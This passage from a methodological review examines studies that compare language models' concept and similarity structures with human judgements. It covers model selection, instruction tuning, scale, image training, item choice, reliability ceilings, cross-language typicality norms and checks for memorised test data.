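Studdiford and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran the broadest comparison. They gave 77 open models the triplet task with a fixed reference, using one prompt, 128 THINGS objects and 35,000 triplets per model. Each model's score is the share of variance its embedding has in common with the human embedding.

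The best model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scored 0.49, and the worst, GPT-J-6B, scored 0.03. A researcher who tested only one of them would have reported either moderate alignment with humans or almost none.

To find out how models with high alignment differ from those with low alignment, Studdiford and colleagues first related alignment to one property at a time. They then used a regression to estimate how alignment changes with each property when the others stay fixed. The table includes the two main parts of a layer: attention heads, which mix in information from surrounding tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

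| Property | Correlation with alignment | Effect with other properties fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Tuned models better | Better (strongest predictor) |
| Length of each token's vector | 0.54 | Better |
| Width of feed-forward blocks | 0.40 | Better |
| Longest text the model accepts | 0.35 | Better |
| Number of attention heads | 0.52 | Worse |
| Size of attention matrices | 0.30 | Not significant |
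| Number of parameters | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Amount of training text | 0.33 | Not significant |
| Training on images | No difference | Worse |

Together, the properties explained 78 percent of the variance in alignment. The abstract lists larger attention heads among the strongest predictors, but this is true only when each property is considered alone. The negative effect of training on images was barely significant, and the collection contained few models trained that way.

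The main results did not depend on the choice of objects. The researchers repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words, and instruction tuning again predicted better alignment. They also drew 10,000 random subsets of 50 models and found similar effects.

### What the regression can establish

A regression over existing models can show which properties correlate with alignment, but not which ones cause it, because developers don't vary them independently. For example, the maximum length of text a model accepts can correlate with alignment without directly improving it, since a triplet question takes only a few words. Models that accept long texts probably also had better training in other respects. Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that they could not include the composition of the training data because developers seldom document it.

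The regression shows that the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, adds little to a prediction of how human-like the model is once we know its other properties. It doesn't show that a bigger model would be no more human-like, because it holds vector length fixed, and vector length accounts for much of the difference in size between models. In the usual design, a model has roughly 12 × layers × (vector length)² parameters. With 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 6.4 billion, and doubling the vector length would quadruple it.

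The 77 models also provide less evidence than 77 unrelated models would. About half of those in the published ranking belong to the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, and many are versions of the same model. If 77 models came from 11 families of seven, with a correlation of 0.5 between members of a family, they would provide about as much evidence as 77 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) ≈ 19 unrelated models. The regression partly accounts for this by giving each family its own baseline. Random subsets can't correct for the rest, because they come from the same collection.

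Models from different developers can also differ from people in the same way. In a study by Linhardt and colleagues, most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer in meaning to "cat", but "rat" was closer in the internal activity of every model tested that had no instruction tuning.

The evidence that instruction tuning raises alignment is stronger than the regression alone suggests, because the ranking includes 18 models both before and after tuning. Comparing each model with its earlier version holds size, design and original training data fixed. Alignment rose in 15 of the models, and the average gain across all 18 was 0.14.

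It is less clear what instruction tuning improves. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B's alignment rose from 0.18 to 0.44 with tuning. But when Linhardt and colleagues tested the same model's internal activity on their own triplets, agreement with the human majority rose only from 77 to 82 percent. Much of the first gain may therefore come from learning to answer the question. Tuning can also change the model's internal structure, since the agreement Linhardt and colleagues measured rose from 66 to 79 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

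Studdiford and colleagues tried to separate the stages of this training, but their figures for Llama 3.1 8B seem to contain a labelling error. They list the untuned model's score as 0.358, which is higher than the score after the first stage. In their full ranking, however, 0.358 is the score of Tulu 3 8B, a fully tuned version of Llama from the Allen Institute for AI. The apparent drop after the first stage is therefore probably not real.

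### Whether larger models are more human-like

Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared vectors for 20,000 common English words from 21 models with vectors built from WikiData, a public database of facts. They used Procrustes fitting on 80 percent of the words to align the two sets, then tested whether each remaining word landed near its WikiData counterpart. For the best model, OpenAI's ada-002, the right counterpart was among the 50 nearest more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 1.25 percent (50 in 4,000) for guessing. Within each of four model families, larger models generally did better.

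WikiData records facts about things, not people's judgements of how similar or typical they are. A model could match it closely and still disagree with people about how typical a bird a penguin is. The choice of models also weakens the conclusion. Christiansen and colleagues treated ada-002 as the largest member of the GPT family, although OpenAI built it to produce text embeddings and has not published its size. They also tested a fifth family, T5, but left it out of the main comparison after it gave mixed results, which they attributed to its different training.

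Studdiford and colleagues compared models with human judgements, and their ranking includes four sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| 4 billion | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| 12 billion | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| 27 billion | 0.143 | 0.460 |

Among the tuned models, alignment rose sharply between 270 million and 4 billion parameters but hardly changed after that. Without tuning, even the largest model did poorly. In the OLMo 2 family, the rise came at a larger size. The tuned models scored 0.24 at 7 billion parameters, 0.41 at 13 billion and 0.42 at 32 billion. A model probably must reach a certain size before tuning can teach it to do the task well, after which further growth adds little.

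The results for internal activity fit this explanation. Linhardt and colleagues found that larger models gave more human-like answers to prompts, but their internal similarities were not consistently more human-like. Among the models without instruction tuning, the one whose internal similarities agreed most with human judgments had only 450 million parameters.

Model size therefore matters for some measures and over some size ranges. Apart from ada-002, the models Christiansen and colleagues tested had 4 million to 6.9 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether concepts become more human-like as models grow beyond 6.9 billion.

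### Whether training on images helps

Studies that report a benefit from images often change several things at once. Du and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 the name and a short definition of each object, but showed Gemini Pro Vision photographs. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, compared with 31 for ChatGPT-3.5. Gemini's embedding also matched people's brain activity more closely. But ChatGPT-3.5's embedding sorted 83 percent of objects into the correct category, against 78 percent for Gemini's.

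The two models came from different companies, had different training and received differently worded prompts. Even without those differences, the comparison could not separate the effect of training on images from the effect of seeing images during the test.

| | Tested with words | Tested with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on text only | ChatGPT-3.5 in Du and colleagues | Not possible |
| Also trained on images | The image-trained models in Studdiford and colleagues | Gemini in Du and colleagues |

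Du and colleagues compared the top left cell with the bottom right. Studdiford and colleagues compared the two cells on the left, which is the right comparison for measuring the effect of training, and found no benefit. These results don't conflict, because a photograph can show details that a definition of "mug" can't, such as the color of a particular mug. Du and colleagues report that descriptions of the individual photographs would make a text model's answers more human-like.

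A more direct conflict comes from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied naming. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 4,442 words on 18 scales, such as how strongly people experience a thing by sight or how easy it is to imagine, without being shown any images. On the sight scale, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to improve more on scales that were more closely related to sight in the human data, with a correlation of 0.77 across the scales. Xu, Peng and colleagues attributed this pattern to GPT-4's training on images.

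As a check, they measured how closely each scale was related to a non-visual scale instead, and the pattern weakened. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 improved uniformly across the scales, but it doesn't show that images caused the uneven improvement. GPT-3.5 already reached a correlation of 0.90 on how positive or negative a word is, so GPT-4 had little room to improve there. It had far more room on imageability, where the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.91. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, including its training text.

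The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), added a second pair of models, Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. How closely a scale relates to sight explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement from one OpenAI model to the other, but only 26 percent for the Google pair. PaLM 2 returned sensory ratings for only 2,474 of the 4,442 words, which also left gaps in the Google comparison.

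The new version also controlled for how concrete each word was and compared the models with other sets of human ratings. These checks make it more likely that the ratings are valid, but they don't separate the effect of image training from that of the other differences between the models. The paper concedes that the effect of visual training is hard to isolate, but still calls visual input a major factor in GPT-4's improvement.

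One of its additions weakens that explanation. Xu, Peng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. If it also matches GPT-4 on the scales related to sight, training on images can't be necessary for the improvement.

For a convincing test, a researcher would take two copies of a text-only model, train one further on text and images and the other on text alone, and then give both the same questions in words. Until someone does this, there is better evidence that models benefit from being shown photographs during a test than that they benefit from image training itself. The word ratings also raise a separate question about sensory and motor concepts, which depends more on which concepts are tested than on which models.

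### How results age

Many of the best-known conclusions come from studies of models that are now several years old, and OpenAI has withdrawn several of these models or scheduled them for withdrawal.

| Study and year of first release | Main models | OpenAI's shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3, FLAN-T5-XXL, FLAN-UL2 | GPT-3: 4 January 2024 |
| Heyman and Heyman, 2023 | GPT-3.5 | Last version: 23 October 2026 |
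| Le Mens and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | Last version: 23 October 2026 |
| Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Versions used: 13 September 2024 and 26 March 2026 |
| Du and colleagues, 2024 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | Last GPT-3.5 version: 23 October 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues (naming), 2025 | LLaMA3-70B and 66 others | None (open models) |
| Linhardt and colleagues, 2025 | 32 models | None (open models) |
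| Shani and colleagues, 2025 | More than 40 models | None (open models) |
| Studdiford and colleagues, 2025 | 77 models | None (open models) |

Of these studies, only Studdiford and colleagues' includes a model released in 2026. In their revision, they added OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to see how a model with high scores on standard tests would do. It scored 90.9 on BigBenchHard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but several open models with much lower scores matched people's similarity structure more closely. Even FastText, far smaller than any of the language models, had notably high alignment.

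Among the open models, alignment and BigBenchHard scores correlated at 0.74, so more capable models usually make more human-like similarity judgements. GPT-5.4 shows that researchers can't assume this for the newest models, although this evidence comes from only one model and one task.

No published study appears to have used a model released in 2026 to repeat the three-task comparison of Suresh and colleagues, the typicality ratings by Heyman and Heyman and by Le Mens and colleagues, the 18 rating scales, or the object embeddings of Du and colleagues. It is therefore unknown whether GPT-3's low coherence or GPT-3.5's moderate typicality correlations still occur in current models.

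A finding that a model can do something lasts longer than a finding that models can't. If one model has a human-like similarity structure, later releases can't change the fact that such a structure is possible, whereas a better model can disprove a claim that language models lack one. Studies of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are still evidence about those models, but claims about today's language models need new tests.

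### When a model changes or disappears

According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's page listing withdrawn models, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, but can give as little as two weeks for a preview. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard interface, although some customers may be able to arrange continued access.

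Six months is short compared with the time it can take to publish a paper. Xu, Peng and colleagues submitted theirs to *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023, and the journal published it in June 2025. OpenAI had shut down the version of GPT-3.5 they used nearly nine months before publication, so readers could not repeat that part of the experiment in the ordinary way.

The model behind a name can also change. Xu, Peng and colleagues collected their GPT-4 ratings between 28 May and 11 June 2023 under the name "gpt-4", which OpenAI later used for a version dated 13 June. Anyone who reran the code after the switch would have tested a different model, perhaps without noticing. If the results differed, nobody could tell whether that was because the original finding was unreliable or because the model had changed.

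If researchers record the dated version, the settings and the day of each test, and publish every raw answer, others can check the analysis. They still can't try a new prompt or read the model's internal activity, so the study also needs at least one open model whose files anyone can keep.

Open models need precise records too. Studdiford and colleagues give "gpt-oss-20b" a score of 0.087 in their ranking. That is the name of an open model OpenAI released in 2025, but the reference for it in their list of models is to GPT-NeoX-20B, a different model from 2022. Readers can't tell which model produced the low score.

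### Matching the models to the claim

The broader the claim, the more varied the models have to be.

| Claim | Models to test |
|---|---|
| This model gives human-like answers | One dated version |
| A language model can have a human-like similarity structure | One clear success, preferably in an open model |
| A kind of training improves alignment | The same models with and without it, from several families |
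| Larger models are more human-like | Several sizes with similar training, in each of several families |
| Current models have or lack human-like concepts | The strongest recent models from several developers, with the date in the claim |
| Language models in general have or lack them | Many families, with old and new models, small and large ones, and different kinds of training |

For the last four claims, adding a new model family is usually more useful than adding another version of a model already in the study. Researchers should choose the models before seeing any results and report all of them, including families that break the pattern, as T5 did.

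A small team can follow this rule with about 23 models instead of 77. It could take a small and a large open model from each of five developers, testing each with and without instruction tuning, and add two or three of the strongest closed models. The team could then compare the effects of size and tuning within each family and check whether the results extend to the systems most people use.

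## Choosing the concepts and the human data

Badly chosen items can make a study misleading even if it tests a varied set of models. If a study asks only about crocodiles, snakes, hammers and saws, any model that can tell an animal from a tool will look human-like, even if it has learned little else about these things. The choice of people matters too, because a study can only show how well a model matches the group whose answers the researcher has.

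### When one contrast produces the whole score

Suresh and colleagues used 15 tools and 15 reptiles, which make 435 pairs. Of these, 225 combine a tool with a reptile and 210 combine two items from the same category.

Suppose we have two similarity structures for these items, one from people and one from a model. In both, the distance between two items averages 1.0 if one is a tool and the other a reptile, and 0.2 if they are in the same category. Each distance also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, independent between the two structures. The structures therefore have only the separation between tools and reptiles in common. For example, the crocodile might be closest to the alligator in one and to the gecko in the other.

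To find how much variance the divide creates, multiply the two shares of pairs by the squared difference between the averages:

(225/435) × (210/435) × (1.0 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.160

The noise adds 0.1² = 0.010 to the variance of each structure. Only the variance from the divide is common to both, so the expected correlation is 0.160 / 0.170 ≈ 0.94. Its square is about 0.89, so the structures share 89 percent of their variance even though their similarities among reptiles are unrelated.

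Procrustes scores behave a little differently from ordinary correlations, but they too can be high when the structures disagree within categories. Suresh and colleagues chose categories with subgroups, such as snakes, lizards and crocodiles, and GPT-3's checked feature lists reproduced some of these subgroups. But its triplet answers produced a very different arrangement of the items within each category than people's answers did, even though the two triplet structures shared 80 percent of their variance.

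Many triplets can also be answered from the divide alone. If the reference and both options are drawn at random from the 30 items, exactly one option belongs to the reference's category in 52 percent of triplets. If people always chose that option and answered the other triplets at random, an embedding that captured only the divide would predict all of the 52 percent and half of the remaining 48, or 76 percent. The real embeddings predicted 75 percent of people's held-out answers and 78 percent of GPT-3's. People probably did not answer the other triplets at random, since a few errors on the first group and some agreement on the rest would give a similar total. But accuracy at this level is not evidence that an embedding captures anything finer than the divide.

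### Looking inside each category

Researchers can fix this by calculating agreement separately for the 105 pairs of reptiles and the 105 pairs of tools. In the imaginary example, the expected correlation within each category is zero, and the measured correlation would typically differ from that by about 0.1 by chance. A model that arranges reptiles as people do would have a clearly higher correlation. In real data, the pairs are not independent, because each reptile appears in 14 of them. A researcher can allow for this by shuffling the reptiles' names in one structure many times and checking how often the shuffled correlation is as high as the real one.

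Suitable human data already exist. *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings* (2023) describes ratings that Richie and Bhatia collected for eight categories of about 20 to 30 words each, including birds, furniture and professions. People compared only words from the same category. *Context Matters* (2019) tested ten animals and ten vehicles separately. Embeddings trained on nature articles predicted the similarities among animals with a correlation of 0.71, better than general-purpose embeddings did, and embeddings trained on text suited to vehicles did better on vehicles. The choice of category can therefore change which model looks most human-like.

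Adding categories does not solve the problem by itself. A set of 150 items in ten equal categories has 11,175 pairs, but only 1,050 of them, or 9 percent, are within a category. The set can test whether a model places birds closer to fish than to furniture, but an overall score will still be a poor measure of how the model represents differences within a category, such as those between robins and penguins. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends a diverse set of items, some of them controlled to separate features that usually occur together, and a further test on categories left out of the original analysis.

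A dominant feature can also mislead researchers who compare internal activity. In experiments with small neural networks, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that two networks computing the same kind of complex feature could look less similar to each other than to a network computing only simple features.

Correlations within a category are usually lower, partly because the differences among reptiles, for example, are small compared with the noise. A researcher therefore needs to know how well people agree on pairs within a category, not just on all pairs together. In the 30-item study, the reliability of people's pairwise ratings was 0.98, but ten people could produce a figure close to that if they agreed only that items from different categories, such as lizards and hammers, are dissimilar.

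### Feelings, senses and movements

The result also depends on which aspect of a concept the test covers. Xu, Peng and colleagues divided their 18 word-rating scales into three domains.

| Domain | Number of scales | Example of what people rated | Source of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 | How exciting or calming "flower" is | Glasgow Norms, 829 people |
| Sensory | 6 | How much they experience a flower by smelling | Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people |
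| Motor | 5 | How much they experience a flower through actions of the torso | Lancaster Norms |

The models received nearly the same instructions as the human participants. When asked how much they experienced something, the models responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it. The models' answers are therefore estimates of what people would report.

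For each scale, the researchers tested whether each of four models agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of such a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons in the non-sensorimotor domain, 4 of 24 in the sensory domain and 2 of 20 in the motor domain. The six sensory and motor comparisons with no such evidence all involved GPT-4. The human benchmark used 22,730 pairs of people for each Glasgow scale but only 105 for each sense. A shortfall is harder to detect with fewer pairs, so the smaller sample should have helped the models on the senses.

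Xu, Peng and colleagues summarise this as a decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor aspects, but the pattern differed between OpenAI's and Google's models. When the researchers compared how people and models arranged the words using all the scales in a domain together, the correlations for OpenAI's models were only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor scales, but about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For Google's models, the correlations were more than 0.2 lower on the sensory scales and about equally low on the motor scales.

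Some of the sensory gap may come from the choice of statistic. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) also found lower agreement with the Lancaster ratings than with the Glasgow ones. For taste and smell, where most words score near the bottom of the scale, the result depended on whether the researchers correlated the ratings themselves (Pearson) or their ranks (Spearman).

Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 words name foods. People rate the foods about 4 for taste and the rest about 0.2, with random variation of about 0.2. A model gives similar ratings, but its random variation is unrelated to theirs. The Pearson correlation is about 0.97, because both sets of ratings clearly separate foods from everything else. The Spearman correlation is only about 0.27, because it depends heavily on the order of the other 90 words, which is random. Neither correlation shows whether the model can distinguish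 stronger-tasting foods from weaker ones. To find out, the researcher has to analyse the foods alone.

Xu, Peng and colleagues used Spearman correlation, so their scores may understate how much the models encode about taste and smell. The two statistics generally agreed on the other Lancaster scales, so the choice between them can't explain the weak results for movement.

*Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found a similar weakness in ratings of metaphors. The models' familiarity ratings were good for mental metaphors but only moderately good for physical ones, and the paper recommends using items that depend little on the senses or movement. This is sensible advice for getting usable ratings from a model, but in a test of a model's concepts it would remove the items the model is most likely to fail.

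### Abstract and concrete words

A word's concreteness doesn't determine whether a question about it concerns the senses. People can rate a concrete word like "flower" on how exciting it is, and an abstract word like "justice" on how far they experience it by hearing. Xu, Peng and colleagues found no clear overall effect of concreteness on how well models matched people, but two other studies suggest that it matters a great deal.

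Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, had 40 German speakers pick the odd one out in every possible triplet of 40 nouns. They compared the resulting similarity structure with that of the input-layer vectors of older models, including word2vec, BERT and GPT-2. They then subtracted the part of each vector that the word's concreteness could predict and repeated the comparison. This lowered the correlation with the human similarity structure by 20.6 percent on average, while doing the same for word length, frequency or similarity of spelling lowered it by less than 8 percent. Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and language models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions.

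The choice of nouns made this result likely. All 40 came from one cluster of related words, which the researchers picked because its members varied so much in concreteness. They deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract nouns while keeping word length within a narrow range. Concreteness could therefore dominate this set much as the contrast between tools and reptiles dominated the other one. Most of the agreement remained, however, after the researchers subtracted the effect of concreteness. For word2vec, the model with the largest drop, the correlation fell from 0.53 to about 0.39. The subtraction may not have removed concreteness completely, but people and models probably share other information about these nouns.

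Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns. The prompt's example was "sympathy", with the properties hug, friends, joy and sun. They used another model to sort the answers into four kinds: things people can sense, feelings and other internal states, social situations, and verbal associations. They then compared how often people and models gave each kind of property for each noun.

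The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The people had worked in German and the models in English, but a second experiment with English norms gave a similar result. There, no model scored above 0.36 on abstract words, while scores on concrete words ranged from 0.29 to 0.53.

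Part of this gap may come from how the answers were coded. The human ceiling is based on answers that all went through the same coding process, so it leaves out disagreement between coders. In the second experiment, two human coders agreed on only 64 percent of properties. But coding differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap. When the researchers coded three models' answers from the first experiment by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01.

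The same 21 models did much better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as color, emotion and morality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average correlation with people's ratings, at 0.76. Several of the strongest models scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on the sensory scales, so ratings of this kind no longer show much of the sensory weakness that Xu, Peng and colleagues found in older models. Movement remained difficult, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on the one motor scale, which measured how strongly a word relates to self-motion. The much smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69, so Gemini's low score may be due to a different interpretation of the question rather than less knowledge.

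These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Iaia and colleagues tested mainly whether models separate abstract words from concrete ones, while Chlapanis and colleagues looked at differences among abstract words. A model can separate "justice" from "table", as people do, and still list different properties for "justice" than people do. Both studies that used ratings found good agreement between models and people on most non-sensory dimensions when the question named the dimension. The claim that people and models share only concreteness is harder to defend, because GPT-4's pleasantness ratings correlated with people's at 0.93, the same as its concreteness ratings.

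### When the wrong answer is nearly right

The answer options in a question can determine a result, just as the items can. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of sentences in 17 languages. In each pair, one sentence is true, such as "A toaster is used for heating food." The other gives the same property to a different thing, which may be random, such as a wren, or similar to the toaster in some way, such as a coffee maker, a refrigerator or a kettle.

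He et al. tested the model with prompts, sentence probabilities and probes. All the high scores came from pairs with a random wrong option, and scores fell markedly when the wrong option was similar to the right one. They suggest that the model may rely on obvious cues instead of reasoning about concepts.

The drop shows that a high score with random options is weak evidence of detailed knowledge. It doesn't show that the model differs from people, because people also make more mistakes when the options are similar, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Some of the similar options are also debatable. A kettle heats things, and a careful person might wonder whether water counts as food. A fairer test would give people the same pairs and exclude those on which they disagree about the right answer.

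Scores also varied by language. The model did relatively well in English and worse in languages with less training text. Its scores dropped especially far in some languages, such as Hungarian and Catalan. It also tended to do worse in languages that build words from many parts. He and colleagues conclude that the model has no universal semantic reasoning that works across languages.

Translation may also explain some of the low scores. Experts translated the concepts and properties into German and Chinese, GPT-4o translated them into the other languages, and experts checked the results. GPT-4o then assembled the full sentences. The paper's Hungarian example is ungrammatical because "toaster" lacks the ending that marks it as the object of the verb. Assembling sentences from ready-made parts is most likely to cause errors in languages with many such endings, and the model scored lowest in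 those languages. Both sentences in a pair may contain the same mistake, but the mistake still makes them unlike the text the model learned from. Native speakers would have to check the finished sentences before anyone could attribute the low scores to the model's concepts.

### How many raters, and which ceiling

Human ratings contain noise, and averaging over more people reduces it. If the ratings of two individuals correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average over *N* people is:

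N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average rating from *r*, the correlation between individuals' ratings. When *r* is 0.2, an average over 6 people has a reliability of 0.60, and an average over 24 people has a reliability of 0.86. Norms can therefore be reliable even if individuals agree only weakly.

The best score to expect from a model depends on what the researcher compares. The next table continues the example with *r* = 0.2. The "ideal model" always gives the average rating that an unlimited number of people would give.

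| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.20 |
| Ideal model with one person | √0.20 ≈ 0.45 |
| One group of 24 with another group of 24 | 0.86 |
| Ideal model with a group of 24 | √0.86 ≈ 0.93 |

A model can therefore agree with individual people more than they agree with each other, simply by staying close to the average. GPT-4 did this on six of the seven non-sensorimotor scales in the study by Xu, Peng and colleagues.

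The difference between the last two rows may also explain an inconsistency in *The Grounding Gap*. The main text gives a human ceiling of about 0.89 for the rating task, but an appendix gives 0.78. The lower figure is the expected correlation between two groups of people, and its square root is 0.88, close to the higher figure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.76, almost as high as a second group of people would, but well below what an ideal model could reach. A study needs to state which of these two limits it calls the ceiling.

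Some designs provide no ceiling. Iaia and colleagues divided 9,880 triplets among 40 people, who answered 247 each. Every triplet therefore has only one answer, and nobody can calculate how often two people would agree.

More raters reduce noise, but they can't remove real differences between people, such as those the repeated THINGS triplets suggested. Durstewitz and Buehler (*Concept Representations in Vector Space*, 2026) review similar evidence from other tasks, including typicality judgements. They also asked 125 people to write short definitions, and used each person's definitions to predict which things that person would count as examples of a concept. The predictions were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and a ceiling of 89 percent set by people's own consistency. The definitions therefore gave about a third of the possible improvement over guessing.

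Earlier studies that Durstewitz and Buehler cite suggest that people differ more on abstract and social concepts than on concrete ones. People also agree less on how to define broad categories such as fruit than on how to define everyday concepts such as apples. A model's score on "justice" should therefore be compared with a ceiling calculated for abstract words rather than for tools or animals.

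### Typicality in five languages

Each set of norms also comes from people of a particular place and age group. Gupta and colleagues compared typicality across five languages, in eight categories that included fruit, sports and vehicles. The average correlation between the human rankings for a pair of languages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71. It was highest for English and French, and only 0.48 for Spanish and Portuguese, even though their speakers came from neighbouring countries.

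Some of these differences are probably cultural, since people name the vegetables they know, but the original studies also differed in method. The table's last column shows how well GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched the human data in the same language.

| Language | Human participants | Time for each category | Correlation with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 200 university students | 30 seconds | 0.74 |
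| English | 246 adults of all ages | 30 seconds | 0.69 |
| German | 20 people | No limit | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 284 psychology students | 60 seconds | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | More than 300 children, aged 3 to 12 | 30 to 90 seconds, depending on age | 0.17 |

In the Portuguese comparison, the researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to answer as a 35-year-old adult, then compared its answers with those of children. Even a perfect imitation of a Portuguese adult could have scored badly, so the model's low score doesn't show that it lacks human-like concepts in Portuguese.

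The amount of training text in each language does not explain the differences in correlation well. An outside estimate puts French at 2.9 percent of GPT-4o's training text and Spanish at 2.8 percent, but the correlation is 0.74 for French and 0.44 for Spanish. English has about ten times as much text as French but a slightly lower correlation.

The comparisons between languages also rest on very few items. They could use only examples that appeared in all five sets of norms, which left 15 animals but only six vehicles and six items of clothing. With six items, the correlation between two unrelated languages would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Averaging over all eight categories reduces this to about 0.13, which is still too large to draw conclusions from the difference between 0.48 and 0.63. The same word can also mean different things in different places. "Football"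 is a highly typical sport in both the United States and Europe, but it names different games.

### Naming examples and rating them

All five sets are production norms, which count how many people name an item, whereas GPT-4o-mini gave ratings. The number of people who name an item depends on how typical it is, but also on how familiar the word is, how recently people came across it and what they have just named. Penguins may come to mind easily because they are memorable, even if nearly everyone considers them unusual birds. In a rating task, every participant sees every item, so familiar items have less of an advantage.

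Production norms also contain little information about rare items. If nobody names the kumquat in 30 seconds, it gets no score, even though people could easily rate it. Small samples make this worse. With 20 participants, an item's score moves in steps of 5 percentage points, and the standard error for an item that half of all people would name is 11 points, compared with about 3 for 246 participants. With only 20 participants, the German norms therefore can't reliably separate an item that half the population would name from one that 40 percent would name.

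Researchers can avoid the mismatch by giving the model the same task as the people. The model should name examples if the human data are production norms, and a model prompted for ratings should be compared with human ratings. If only production norms exist, the researcher can find a language that has both kinds of data for the same items and calculate how well they correlate in people. If the model's ratings match production norms as well as people's ratings do, an imperfect match doesn't show that the model is less human-like.

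### Separating the model's failure from the norms' faults

A model's low score in one language can come from its answers, the human data, or both. Gupta and colleagues' comparisons across languages help separate these causes by showing how well each set of model answers matches norms from other countries.

When GPT-4o-mini answered in French, German or Spanish, its ratings correlated at more than 0.58 with the English-language norms, which came from adults. In Portuguese, the correlation was below 0.39. Neither comparison directly involved the Portuguese children, so their age can't be the whole explanation. There was probably also a problem with the model's knowledge or with the prompt, which GPT-4o had translated.

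German and Spanish show the opposite pattern. The model's answers in these languages matched the American norms better than the norms from Germany and Spain. The local norms may be poor, or the model may have learned an American view of the categories and applies it in every language. The first explanation is plausible for German, which had a small sample, but less so for Spanish, which had 284 participants. The items also differed, because comparisons within a language used every example, while comparisons between languages used only the few that all five sets shared.

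New human data would settle the matter better than further analysis of the old norms. A researcher could ask 30 adults in Portugal and 30 in each of the other countries to rate about 20 items per category, using the same translated question that the model receives. Even if two people's ratings correlated at only 0.3, the average over 30 people would have a reliability of 0.93. If GPT-4o-mini still matched Portuguese adults much less well than it matched the others, the children's norms could not be the reason for the gap.

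## Changing the test to rule out memorised answers

Another advantage of newly collected ratings is that they cannot be in any model's training text. Most human norms have been public for years, and Rosch's for half a century, so the training text may contain the numbers that a researcher compares the model's answers with, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

A model can reach a moderate correlation with the norms by memorising only some of the published ratings. Suppose a model has memorised half of them but has no other information about fruit. If its remaining answers are random, with the same average and spread as the real ratings, its answers overall will correlate with the norms at about 0.5. GPT-3.5's correlation with the English-language norms was 0.63, which doesn't rule out memorisation.

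A model that hasn't memorised the answers to a test may still rely on remembered examples of a concept. It might store thousands of sentences about birds and rate a new bird by comparing it with them, which is roughly what exemplar theory proposes for people. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) showed that models that only memorise can appear to learn general knowledge about a class before they learn about its members. Success on new questions rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't prove that a model has stored an abstract rule.

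### Ways to check for memorised answers

| Check | What the researcher does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Shows the model part of a published data set and asks it to continue | A model can learn from data that it can't recite |
| Search | Looks for the test questions in the training text | Most developers keep this text private, and a search can miss rewordings |
| New items | Writes questions that nobody has published | The new questions may be harder than the old ones |
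| Altered items | Changes a known question so that the familiar answer is wrong | The change may add an unrelated difficulty |

Uyeda and Mandler's norms would suit a test of whether a model has memorised published ratings. If a model is given the rating for orange and produces the exact ratings for banana and strawberry, the table was almost certainly in its training data, because knowledge of fruit isn't enough to predict ratings to the second decimal place.

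New test items can use invented concepts. COMPS, a test described in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), introduces a new concept and checks whether the model gives it the right properties, even when unrelated concepts might interfere. But the writer's expectations can bias new items. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) tested whether models can name unfamiliar pieces of program code. The researchers wrote the code themselves while expecting the models to fail, and they acknowledge that they may have made the names unfairly hard to guess. They recommend having someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the code.

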